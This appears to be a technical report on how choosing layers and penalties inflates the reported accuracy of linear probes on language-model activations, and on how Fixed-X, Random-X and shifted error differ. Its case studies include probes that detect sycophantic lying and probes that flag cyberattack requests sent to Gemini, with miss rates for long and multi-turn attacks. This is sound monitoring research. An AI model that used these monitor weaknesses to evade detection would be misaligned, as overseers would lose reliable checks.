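# Choosing linear probes of model internals: how selection inflates reported accuracy and how to correct for it

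## What a linear probe is and what is chosen when one is fitted

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that predicts a label from a neural network's internal activations. Fitting the probe leaves the network unchanged. The label might record whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a statement is true, or what kind of event comes next in a story. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. This inference depends on the probe's score, which can be too high for reasons unrelated to the network.

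Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes under that name, for image classifiers, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because a researcher can place many of them at different depths in a network without altering it.

### Activations and the running example

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In models that generate text, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so many researchers read the activation at the last token of a sentence.

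Suppose a researcher has n = 1,000 sentences, half of them grammatical and half not, and a 32-layer model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. A twelve-token sentence gives 32 × 12 = 384 activation vectors, one for each layer and token. She picks one layer and the last token, so each sentence becomes a list x of p = 4,096 numbers with a label y. A model of this size is ordinary. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed six models for grammaticality in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, and three of them (OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) have the same number of layers and dimensions. Their labelled set was far larger than hers, with 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, plus copies they corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words.

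### Three ways to fit the probe

A probe has a weight vector w, with one weight per dimension, and an intercept b. Its output for a sentence is w·x + b. The usual fitting methods minimise different quantities.

Least squares codes the labels as +1 and −1 and minimises the average squared gap between label and output:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)²

An output above zero counts as "grammatical". With 4,096 weights and 1,000 labels, many different sets of weights can almost always reproduce every label exactly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

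Ridge regression adds a charge on the squared length of the weight vector, with strength λ:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Any λ above zero gives a unique answer, and a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. The widely used Python library scikit-learn has a classifier version, *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifier*, which converts the labels to −1 and 1 and then treats the task as regression.

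Penalised logistic regression turns the output into a probability and charges the probe for giving the correct label a low one:

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

Squared error and logistic loss differ on easy examples. If the label is +1 and the output is 3, squared error penalizes the gap of 2, while the logistic loss is close to zero. No exact formula gives the weights that minimize the logistic loss, but the problem is convex, so, as Alain and Bengio pointed out, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

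The same value of λ can mean a different penalty strength in different studies. Some papers multiply λ by half the squared length, so their λ = 2 is equivalent to λ = 1 above. scikit-learn's logistic regression instead uses a parameter C, where a larger value means a weaker penalty. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations, because dimensions with small values need larger weights, which are penalised more. Researchers therefore usually standardise each dimension first, using means and standard deviations from the training examples alone.

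### Training, validation and test sets

A probe can reproduce coin-toss labels, so its error on the examples it was fitted to is weak evidence. The standard remedy is to keep some examples out of the fit. The researcher might divide her 1,000 sentences into a training set of 600, a validation set of 200 and a test set of 200. She fits every candidate probe on the training set, uses the validation set to choose one, and then uses the test set once, to score the probe she chose.

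A comparison on 200 sentences is noisy, because an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of the same labels. The researcher randomly splits the examples into K equal folds. For each fold, she fits the probe on the other folds and scores it on the one left out, then she averages the K scores. With K = 5 and 1,000 sentences, each fit uses 800 and each score 200, and every sentence receives a prediction from a probe that was fitted without it. The average describes five probes fitted on 800 sentences each, not the final probe that she would fit on all 1,000.

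Assigning examples to folds at random is a problem when some examples are closely related, because the training folds may contain examples related to a held-out one. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026), which predicts people's brain signals from a model's activations word by word, keeps all the words of a sentence in one fold for this reason. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) groups its five folds by passage.

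Researchers have not always treated holding data out as a firm rule in probing. Alain and Bengio defined a training, a validation and a test loss for each probe and thought the validation loss "more meaningful", but said it might be hard to track in some set-ups. They wanted to build intuition about a network, and argued that a researcher who found the readings useful for that need not worry much about which loss to monitor. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, they nonetheless reported validation error, which fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would make its readings meaningless. For another network, Inception v3, they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, which at one point in the network were drawn from 426,320.

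### What the researcher chooses

Before fitting a probe, a researcher must choose the layer, the token position or pooling, the number of components, λ, the subset of features and the type of probe.

Theory gives little help in choosing the layer. Alain and Bengio found that probes improved at almost every layer towards the output, but their labels were the classes the network had learned to predict. In language models, the best layer is often near the middle. Wang and colleagues used validation data to pick layers 11, 14 and 15 for their three 32-layer models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) avoids the choice by fitting a ridge classifier on nearly every layer and combining the outputs with a second model. It still compares three ways of turning many tokens into one vector: taking the last token, averaging over tokens (mean pooling), and taking the largest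 value in each dimension (max pooling).

That choice can change the score a good deal. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling meant applying a probe fitted at the last token to every token and keeping the highest score. This did worse than using the last token alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Max pooling might have done better with a probe fitted on all tokens.

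A researcher who compresses the activations with principal component analysis (PCA) before fitting the probe must also choose how many components to keep. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most and keeps only the leading ones. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* cuts 3,584 dimensions to 50 because about 5,000 words per participant are too few for reliable regression on the full vector. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) keeps 64 and *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) keeps 100, each after finding almost no difference from the full activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tries six values from 4 to 64 and reports that peak accuracy across layers stays within a band of 5 percentage points, which is reassuring about its default of 16. However, someone who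 reported the best of the six values could still gain up to 5 points over the worst, in addition to any gain from reporting the best layer.

However, the directions of highest variance are not necessarily relevant to what a probe is meant to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations along those directions and found true and false statements mixed together. The directions that separated them had lower variance, so keeping only the few directions of highest variance could remove the information a probe needs.

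Most researchers try a grid of values for λ. Wang and colleagues tried eight, from 1/4 to 32, at every layer. They also selected features by penalizing the absolute size of the weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. About ten features from all the layers combined were enough for a working probe. Ying and colleagues compared types of probe, testing logistic regression against two older methods, difference of means and linear discriminant analysis. The weight vector in difference of means is the line from one class average to the other. Linear discriminant analysis corrects that line for the spread within each class.

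These choices multiply, so if the researcher in the running example stays with logistic regression on the last token and tries 10 penalties at each of 32 layers, she has 32 × 10 = 320 candidates. Adding mean and max pooling raises the total to 960, and trying four numbers of components for each of those raises it to 3,840. The search can also be small. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses one candidate, a probe with C = 1 at layer 15, which the rest of the study already used. It averages the score over eight repeats, each with 1,000 new training prompts and 1,000 new test prompts.

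### One protocol from start to finish

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's activations at the end of one event in a story predict what kind of event follows. Its search is the same size as the one in the running example, and the paper states the rules for it. Four models wrote 500 stories each. Another language model marked the events and labelled each for three attributes: a change within a character, a change between characters, and a change in the story's world. Each probe predicted one attribute at one horizon, which is the number of events ahead.

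For each model, they split the stories into 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and kept all samples from a story together. For every combination of layer, horizon and attribute, they fitted five logistic probes, with penalty strengths λ of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They kept the λ with the highest average precision on the validation stories, and chose the larger λ in an exact tie. Average precision is high when the probe ranks positive examples near the top. For a probe that gives every example the same score, it equals the proportion of examples that are positive.

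Then, for each model, they chose the layer with the highest validation score, averaged over the three attributes and every horizon that had enough data. They broke ties in favor of the earlier layer. They did not refit on the combined training and validation stories, so they tested the same probes they had selected.

| Model | Layers | Layer and λ settings per prediction task | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
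| OLMo | 64 | 320 | 22 |
| Qwen | 64 | 320 | 20 |
| Gemma | 60 | 300 | 36 |
| Mistral | 40 | 200 | 21 |

For OLMo, 11 horizons and three attributes make 33 prediction tasks, so the whole search takes 64 × 5 × 33 = 10,560 fits. The layer rule limits the freedom of this search because a single layer has to serve all 33 tasks, so a lucky score on one task has little effect on which layer is chosen. On the test stories, OLMo's next-event probes reached an average precision of 0.701, against 0.472 for a constant score. Jung and colleagues also plotted the test scores of all the other layers, but they labeled the plot exploratory and did not change their choices. In a separate experiment, they chose the layer by a single attribute at the next event, which for OLMo gave layer 27 instead of 22.

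### How a score misleads

Suppose the researcher with 1,000 sentences reports 90% accuracy. She may have scored the probe on the same sentences she fitted it to. With 4,096 weights, the probe could have reached 100% accuracy on those sentences even if their labels had been assigned by coin toss, while its accuracy on new sentences labelled the same way would be 50%. Statisticians call the expected gap between training error and prediction error "optimism", and for some probes they can estimate it from the training fit alone.

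Suppose instead that she scored all 320 candidates on fresh validation sentences and reported the highest score. Each score depends partly on the probe's quality and partly on luck, and the highest is likely to have benefited from luck. Even if all 320 probes were equally accurate, the highest score would probably be above their shared accuracy. This bias, called selection optimism, comes from choosing the maximum, since each candidate's score was unbiased before she chose. The chosen probe's score on a test set that she uses only once, after choosing, doesn't have this bias.

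Even a clean test set can mislead if its sentences differ in type from those the probe will be used on. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, and their probes scored above 0.95 AUROC within each type of data. They then applied probes fitted on plain true and false statements to sycophantic lying, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user, and to a setting where the prompt asks for falsehoods, so that true statements count as lies. AUROC fell to about 0.55. A probe fitted on all the types together did well on each, so the activations contained a usable direction that the narrow training data had failed to reveal. The 0.95 may be a good estimate for new statements of the same type, but the lower score is the relevant one for anyone who wants to detect sycophantic lying.

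## Deciding which error to report: same inputs, new inputs or a different kind of data

As the truth probes show, the same probe can score very differently on different prediction tasks. Before a researcher can say that a score is too high, she has to say which task it should describe. With her 1,000 sentences, she might want to predict how another person would label the same sentences, or how people would label new sentences of the same kind or of a different kind.

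### Fixed-X, Same-X and Random-X error

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give definitions that separate the first two tasks. They assume that each label is an average plus noise:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here f(x) is the average label at activation x, and the noise ε has the same variance σ² at every x. Write f̂(x) for the fitted probe's output. Let ỹᵢ be a fresh label at the training input xᵢ, with noise of its own, and let (x₀, y₀) be a new example from the distribution that produced the training set. Then:

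Fixed-X error = E[(1/n) Σ (ỹᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²], with x₁, …, xₙ held fixed

Same-X error = Fixed-X error averaged over random draws of x₁, …, xₙ

Random-X error = E[(y₀ − f̂(x₀))²]

Fixed-X error is the probe's error when someone labels the researcher's 1,000 sentences again. Same-X error averages this over all the sets of 1,000 sentences she might have collected, but the probe still predicts only on inputs it was trained on. Random-X error is the probe's error on newly collected and labelled sentences. Much of classical statistics concerns Fixed-X error, while people in machine learning nearly always mean Random-X error when they speak of generalisation.

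Same-X error needs little separate treatment, because Rosset and Tibshirani show that an unbiased estimate of Fixed-X optimism is also unbiased for Same-X optimism. In their view, most prediction problems violate the assumption that new inputs will match the training inputs.

Random-X error is an average over training sets too, so it describes a method of fitting probes. The researcher's 200 test sentences estimate only the error of the one probe she has.

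### Why new inputs usually raise the error

The noise in a new label is independent of the training set, so it adds σ² to the error of any probe. The rest of the error is the squared gap between the average label f(x₀) and the probe's output f̂(x₀). To divide that gap further, imagine that the researcher keeps her training sentences, has people relabel them many times, and refits the probe each time. Let m(x) be the average output of those probes at x. Bias (squared, here and below) is the squared distance from m(x₀) to f(x₀), and variance is the spread of the outputs around m(x₀):

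Random-X error = σ² + E[(m(x₀) − f(x₀))²] + E[Var(f̂(x₀))]

The same steps at a training input x₁ give:

Same-X error = σ² + B + V, where B = E[(m(x₁) − f(x₁))²] and V = E[Var(f̂(x₁))]

Rosset and Tibshirani define the excess bias B⁺ as the bias at new inputs minus B, and the excess variance V⁺ as the variance at new inputs minus V. Therefore:

Random-X error = σ² + B + V + B⁺ + V⁺

Training error is the same in both settings, so Random-X optimism equals Same-X optimism plus B⁺ + V⁺. A correction derived for Fixed-X error leaves out both excess terms.

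For least squares with a unique solution, Rosset and Tibshirani proved that neither excess term can be negative. For the bias term, they remove the noise and compare two probes, one fitted to the average labels of the training sentences and the other to the average labels of a second batch of the same size. On the second batch, the first probe's squared error can't be lower than the second probe's, because least squares chose the second probe's weights to minimize squared error there. Both batches come from the same distribution, so each probe has the same expected error on its own batch. The first probe's expected error is therefore at least as large on a new batch as on its own.

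The variance grows because new sentences can lie along directions that the training sentences barely covered, where the data leave the weights uncertain. How much it grows depends mainly on p/n. The theorem does not apply to the researcher's full activations, because least squares has no unique solution with 4,096 weights and 1,000 labels. It would apply if she kept a fixed set of 50 dimensions.

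The excess bias is zero if f is linear, but it can be large otherwise. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 100 examples with 50 features, where the true average was a sum of absolute values, and found that the excess bias was larger than B.

In ridge regression, the excess bias is still never negative, but the excess variance becomes negative when λ is large enough. The output at x is then roughly a sum of the training labels, each weighted by the dot product of its sentence's activation with x. For a training sentence, this sum includes the sentence's own label, weighted by the squared length of its activation. That weight is usually much larger than the dot product of two different activations, so label noise changes the outputs at training sentences more than the outputs at new ones.

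Rosset and Tibshirani confirmed this with 300 examples, 100 independent normal features and labels that were pure noise. The variance at new inputs fell below the variance at training inputs once λ passed about 250 (about 0.83 in the ridge formula given earlier, which averages the squared errors instead of adding them up). As λ grew further, the ratio of the two variances approached n/(n + p + 1) = 300/401, or about 0.75. Both biases were zero because there was no signal, so the lower variance made Random-X error lower than Same-X error. A probe for a real property also has excess bias, which raises Random-X error relative to Same-X error. Since both variances also shrink towards zero as λ grows, the exception is a poor reason to expect Fixed-X error to be a safe upper limit.

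### What a fresh label means for a fixed set of sentences

Apart from rounding, a network computes the same activation each time it processes the same sentence. "Fresh labels at the same inputs" must therefore mean labelling the same sentences again, which makes more sense for some labels than for others.

Suppose people rated the researcher's sentences for grammaticality and sometimes disagreed. A new rater would label some sentences differently, so she can sensibly ask how well her probe would predict that rater's judgements of these 1,000 sentences. The variance of the label noise differs between sentences. If 90% of raters call a sentence grammatical, the average label is 0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If raters split evenly, the variance is 1. The proof that excess variance is nonnegative assumes equal noise at every input, so it does not apply here. The proof that excess bias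 is nonnegative does not need that assumption.

In many probing datasets, the label for a given input never varies. Ying and colleagues asked a language model for true claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" and then for false versions such as "Berlin is the capital of France". Relabelling these claims correctly would give the same labels. The same is true if a researcher shuffles the words of some sentences to make them ungrammatical and the label records only whether she shuffled them.

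For such a set, σ² is zero and each fresh label equals the old one. Fixed-X error therefore equals training error, and Fixed-X optimism is zero however many weights the probe has. A probe that reproduces all 1,000 labels has a Fixed-X error of zero, but this is no evidence of how well it does on new sentences. The variance terms are also zero, because refitting the probe to identical labels gives identical weights. Random-X error reduces to B + B⁺, so all the error on new sentences is bias.

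A researcher can easily mistake this bias for noise. Suppose she fits least squares to 50 dimensions. The usual estimate of the noise variance divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p, and its expected value is σ² + B × n/(n − p). If B is 0.30 and the labels contain no noise, the estimate will average 0.30 × 1,000/950 ≈ 0.32, all of it due to what a linear function of those 50 dimensions misses.

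The labels could still have genuine noise if f(x) were the average label over all sentences with the same values on the 50 dimensions she kept, because two such sentences could have different labels. A fresh label would then belong to a new sentence that matches an old one on all 50 numbers. Nobody can collect a sample of such sentences, and a researcher who is willing to imagine new sentences has little reason to require that they match the old ones.

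### Whether to treat the inputs as fixed

Statisticians justify holding inputs fixed on the grounds that, if a regression model is correct, the distribution of the inputs carries no information about the weights. They call such inputs "ancillary" and conclude that they can condition on whichever inputs they observed. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) sets out this argument before criticising it. Rosset and Tibshirani consider the Same-X view appropriate for questions about the weights themselves, where new prediction points play no role, but that view still treats the training inputs as random rather than fixed.

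Random-X error also requires a distribution of new inputs, which a probing dataset made of template sentences may not have. If a researcher has written every sentence her templates allow, there are no new ones to sample, and her results describe the complete set.

The argument from ancillarity fails when the model is wrong. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that if the true average is not linear, the best linear fit depends on where the inputs fall. For example, if the true average is x², the best straight line has a slope of 1 over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 but a slope of 3 over inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though the relation between input and label is the same. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the result to other types of regression, so it also applies to logistic probes.

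A probe's weight vector therefore depends on the sentences as well as the network. A probe fitted to short template sentences and one fitted to newspaper prose could have different directions even if the network represents grammaticality the same way in both. Few researchers would assume that the average label is exactly linear in the activations, so the case for treating the sentences as fixed is weak when they make claims about sentences outside the set. Random-X error is the better default for most probing papers. Fixed-X error suits narrower claims, such as how closely a probe agrees with human raters on a closed list of sentences.

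### A probe that reproduces every label

The choice of error matters most for a probe that fits every training label exactly, which statisticians call an interpolator. Least squares on the researcher's full activations almost always produces one. At each training input the probe's output equals the old label yᵢ, so its Fixed-X error is the average squared difference between two independent labels of the same sentence:

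E[(ỹᵢ − yᵢ)²] = 2σ²

Even a perfect predictor, which outputs f(x), has an error of σ². The interpolator's Fixed-X excess error is therefore 2σ² − σ² = σ², and more data does not reduce it. However, *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) points out that the Random-X excess error of some interpolators goes to zero as n grows. These interpolators fit the noise at the training inputs but stay close to f at almost all other inputs.

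This makes Fixed-X error useless for choosing a layer in the running example, though Random-X error can still distinguish the layers. If least squares reproduces all 1,000 labels at each of the 32 layers, every probe has a Fixed-X error of 2σ², even if one predicts new sentences well and another does no better than chance. The classical measure of degrees of freedom has the same weakness, since it equals n for every interpolator.

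Curth (2024) argues in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that this difference explains some of the surprise at modern machine learning. Textbook intuitions about overfitting often come from settings with fixed inputs, while researchers now judge models on new ones. The errors on fixed and new inputs are usually close in low dimensions, with smooth functions and many examples, so the distinction matters less there.

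### Data from another distribution

All three errors assume that the probe will predict on data like its training data. A researcher who wants to use it elsewhere needs a fourth quantity:

Shifted error = E[(y′ − f̂(x′))²], where (x′, y′) comes from a different distribution

The training set alone cannot provide an estimate of the error on a different kind of data without further assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Cross-validation on the researcher's sentences cannot either, because every fold contains the same kind of sentence.

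A shift in the data can also change which probe is best. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), which probed vision transformers, a type of image model, found that the final layers did worse when the new images differed from the pretraining data, while intermediate layers held up better. The best place to read activations within a layer also depended on the size of the shift. A layer picked for its score on familiar data may therefore be the wrong one for unfamiliar data.

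Choosing the layer on the shifted data means those data no longer provide a clean test, and it can hide part of the effect of the shift. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on textbook-style text. For its main results, it picks, for each style of writing, the layer with the highest held-out AUROC on that style. Under a stricter rule, which picks one layer per model using only textbook validation data, the mean gap between styles is 0.160, larger than under the rules that use data from the other styles. Its broader conclusion, that a change of corpus hurts far more than a change of style, holds under every rule it tried.

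*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) fits probes that predict whether a program is correct, and uses separate data to choose the layer and to test that choice. To score the probes on familiar problems, it chooses the layer on four fifths of the evaluation problems and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for 20 random splits. To score them under a distribution shift, it chooses the layer on all the familiar problems, so no shifted example influences the choice.

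#### Truth probes tuned for transfer

Ying and colleagues wanted a probe that would carry over from one type of truth to another, so they chose its design by cross-domain AUROC, the score of a probe fitted on one type of claim and tested on another. Their dataset covered fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional claims. For Llama-3.3-70B, they first scored every fifth layer using logistic regression on activations averaged over tokens, and kept the best five layers. At those layers they compared three types of probe and three ways of using the tokens, which made 45 combinations, and also tested whether to rescale the activations. They then tried six penalty strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10,000. They chose logistic regression with averaged tokens at layer 33 and a penalty of 10⁻⁴.

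The paper's main results then report transfer among the same five types of claim, so selection inflates those scores somewhat. Five-fold cross-validation does not remove this inflation, because it only prevents a probe from being scored on claims it was fitted to. The inflation is probably small, because the design was chosen on its average over all 20 ordered pairs of types, which luck affects less than a score on one pair. Many of the scores were also close to the maximum. For example, the probe fitted on definitional claims reached 0.99 on empirical ones.

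Tuning affected the low scores on sycophantic lying less, since Ying and colleagues did not tune on that set, on the set where the prompt asks for falsehoods, or on the earlier honesty benchmarks. The AUROC of about 0.55 shows that this design fails to detect sycophantic lying, but another layer or penalty might do better, since the design was tuned for transfer among plain claims. The paper also found that, in two Qwen models, the chat version separated sycophantic lying from other falsehoods more than the base version did, but only with a penalty of 1 instead of the 10⁻⁴ that the tuning had selected.

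Ying and colleagues also found a quantity that predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. It is a cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors, adjusted for the covariance Σ of the test activations:

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

The correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data helps explain why some probes transfer and others do not, but it cannot replace a test on new data. To calculate it for a new type of lie, a researcher must fit a probe on that type, which requires labels she could use to test the old probe directly.

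#### Probes for detecting misuse of Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind could partly foresee how their data would shift (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. But users can send prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request buried in ordinary code.

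Most of their probes are more complex than linear ones. An attention probe passes each token's activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token. The probe they selected for further experiments does this within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest window score. The last column of the table averages results over nine test sets, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

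| Probe | Long prompts in training | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | No | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention | No | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | No | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |

Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks, but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the architecture worked nearly as well, even with only short prompts in the training data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. The table is evidence that each helps with long prompts, but it is weaker evidence about diversity in general, because the training sets differ only in whether they include long prompts.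 Even the better probes missed more than a quarter of the attacks that unfold over several turns.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), by contrast, found that architecture made little difference to robustness under shift, except that linear probes could be much less robust, depending on their training. The type of shift may explain the disagreement. Averaging over a million tokens dilutes a short harmful request. An architecture that keeps the highest score addresses that problem, but it would not obviously help with a change of topic.

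Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and they used different kinds of data for validation and testing. For ordinary traffic, for example, they validated on prompts unrelated to coding and tested on coding prompts. They also excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts from the evaluation because they matched requests in the short training data.

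For each architecture, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. On average, its test loss was only 0.008 lower than the median probe's. For the attention probe, the median test loss was 0.038, the selected probe's was 0.035, and the lowest of the 100 was 0.018. Part of the gap between 0.035 and 0.018 is luck, because 0.018 is the best of 100 test scores. But validation loss was also a poor predictor of loss on a different kind of data, and for one linear probe, the version selected this way did slightly worse than the median.

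The choice of architecture was less fully separated from the test data. Kramár and colleagues picked the windowed probe after comparing test losses, so its 2.64% test error was not measured on untouched data. Two other probes trained without long prompts had slightly lower test errors, so the team did not simply pick the lowest score, but the differences among the three were well within the noise.

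One of those two came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 architectures, and the feedback it received included some long-context data that the main experiments used only for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this contaminated the results much, because the architecture also did well on public datasets with a different model. But the ordinary attention probe did equally well on those datasets and still missed most long attacks, so good performance there doesn't rule out substantial contamination.

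The paper is also inconsistent about its validation data. Its dataset description lists no validation split for long prompts, jailbreaks or multi-turn conversations, but its appendix gives validation counts for all of them, including 429 long attacks. If the team used those examples to set thresholds or choose among starting points, the test scores measure performance on shifts the team had already tuned the probes for.

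## Estimating error from the training fit: degrees of freedom and Mallows' Cp

A researcher can estimate Fixed-X error without holding out any sentences by fitting the probe to all 1,000, computing the training error and adding an estimate of the optimism. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on C P*, worked out this correction for least squares. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, extended it to other models and other measures of error. Both corrections depend on how strongly each label influences its own fitted value.

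### The optimism theorem

Let μᵢ be the average label f(xᵢ) at training sentence i, and let ŷᵢ be the probe's output there. The training label is yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, and a fresh label is ỹᵢ = μᵢ + ε̃ᵢ. The sentences stay fixed, so only the noise is random.

For the fresh label, split the error at μᵢ and expand the square:

E[(ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = E[ε̃ᵢ²] + 2E[ε̃ᵢ(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)] + E[(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

The first term is σ². The middle term is zero, because the fresh noise has mean zero and played no part in the fit. Therefore:

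E[(ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = σ² + E[(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

The same expansion for the training label gives:

E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = σ² + 2E[εᵢ(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)] + E[(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

This time the middle term usually isn't zero, because yᵢ helped to determine ŷᵢ. Since μᵢ is a constant, E[εᵢμᵢ] = 0, which leaves −2E[εᵢŷᵢ]. That equals −2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), where the covariance measures how far the label and its fitted value rise and fall together. Subtracting the training line from the fresh line and averaging over the n sentences gives the optimism theorem:

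Fixed-X optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

A probe that outputs zero for every sentence has zero covariance with the labels, so its optimism is zero. A probe that reproduces every label has Cov(yᵢ, yᵢ) = σ² for each sentence, so its optimism is 2σ², which matches the earlier result for interpolators.

The proof holds however the researcher fits the probe, whether with least squares, logistic regression or a neural network, and even if she picks features by looking at the labels. The noise doesn't have to be normal, and its variance can differ between sentences, because each sentence's variance cancels in the subtraction. Efron also pointed out that, for binary labels, the noise can be correlated between examples, as might happen if one strict rater labelled a whole batch of sentences.

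### Degrees of freedom of a linear method

The covariances depend on the scale of the labels. Dividing their sum by the noise variance removes the scale and gives the degrees of freedom:

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Fixed-X optimism = 2σ² × df/n

For many probes, df has a simple formula. A method is linear in the statistical sense if each fitted value is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. The hat matrix H holds those weights, so ŷᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼyⱼ. If the noise is independent between sentences, only the yᵢ term contributes to the covariance, so Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ. df is then the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries.

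Let X be the matrix with one row per sentence and one column per feature. If no column is a combination of the others, least squares has H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged, so:

df = tr(X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) = tr(XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹) = p

The last trace is that of a p × p identity matrix, so it equals p. An intercept would count as one more column, but the examples below leave it out. The average diagonal entry of the hat matrix is p/n, so with 900 features and 1,000 sentences, raising one label by 1 raises its own fitted value by 0.9 on average.

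If raters disagree more about some sentences than others, the noise variance σᵢ² varies by sentence and the optimism is (2/n) Σ Hᵢᵢσᵢ². Label noise therefore adds most to the optimism at sentences where Hᵢᵢ is large.

Ridge regression is also linear as long as the researcher sets λ without looking at the labels. Let dⱼ be the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, which are the variances of the activations along their principal components if the activations are centred. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) gives a formula that, with λ scaled as in this report's ridge objective, becomes:

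df = Σ dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ)

Each direction counts as a fraction of a parameter. With λ = 1 and three directions whose variances are 9, 1 and 0.01, the fractions are 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.01, which sum to a df of about 1.41. For the researcher's full activations, at most 1,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are positive, so df stays below 1,000 for any positive λ.

### Stein's formula and the lasso

Many methods have no fixed hat matrix, and the covariances involve an average over label sets the researcher doesn't have. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, provided a way round this when the noise is normal with equal variance:

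df = E[Σ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ]

Each term is the rate at which a fitted value changes when the researcher slightly changes that value's label and refits. The sum is an unbiased estimate of df, and she can calculate it from the one set of labels she has. For a linear method, each term is Hᵢᵢ, so the sum is again the trace of H.

Stein's formula requires normal noise, fitted values that change continuously with the labels, and a mild smoothness condition. Labels coded as +1 and −1 don't have normal noise, so the formula isn't exact for a grammaticality probe. It is better suited to continuous labels, such as average ratings or brain signals. The trace formula for least squares and ridge doesn't need normality.

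The best-known use of Stein's formula is for the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Wang and colleagues used this penalty to select features. Rosset and Tibshirani cite the result that, with normal noise and a fixed penalty, the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero weights. If a lasso probe keeps 10 of 4,096 features, 10 is an unbiased estimate of its degrees of freedom, even though the lasso searched all 4,096.

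The search adds covariance, but the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, which removes the same amount. If the researcher then refits the ten features by least squares, she removes the shrinkage while the effect of the search remains, so 10 will usually be too low an estimate of the degrees of freedom.

### Mallows' Cp step by step

For least squares, substituting df = p into the optimism formula gives Mallows' Cp. The procedure is:

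1. Fit each candidate probe by least squares on all n sentences.
2. Compute its training error.
3. Estimate the noise variance once, usually from the largest candidate.
4. Add 2σ̂²p/n to each training error, where σ̂² is the estimated noise variance.
5. Compare the totals.

Suppose the researcher replaces the 4,096 dimensions with the first 100, 500 or 900 principal components, computed in advance from the activations of separate, unlabelled text. Suppose also that the average label is exactly linear in the first 100 components, so none of the three probes has any bias.

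The least-squares fitted values have an average variance of σ²p/n, so the fixed-X error is σ²(1 + p/n). Subtracting the optimism of 2σ²p/n gives an expected training error of σ²(1 − p/n).
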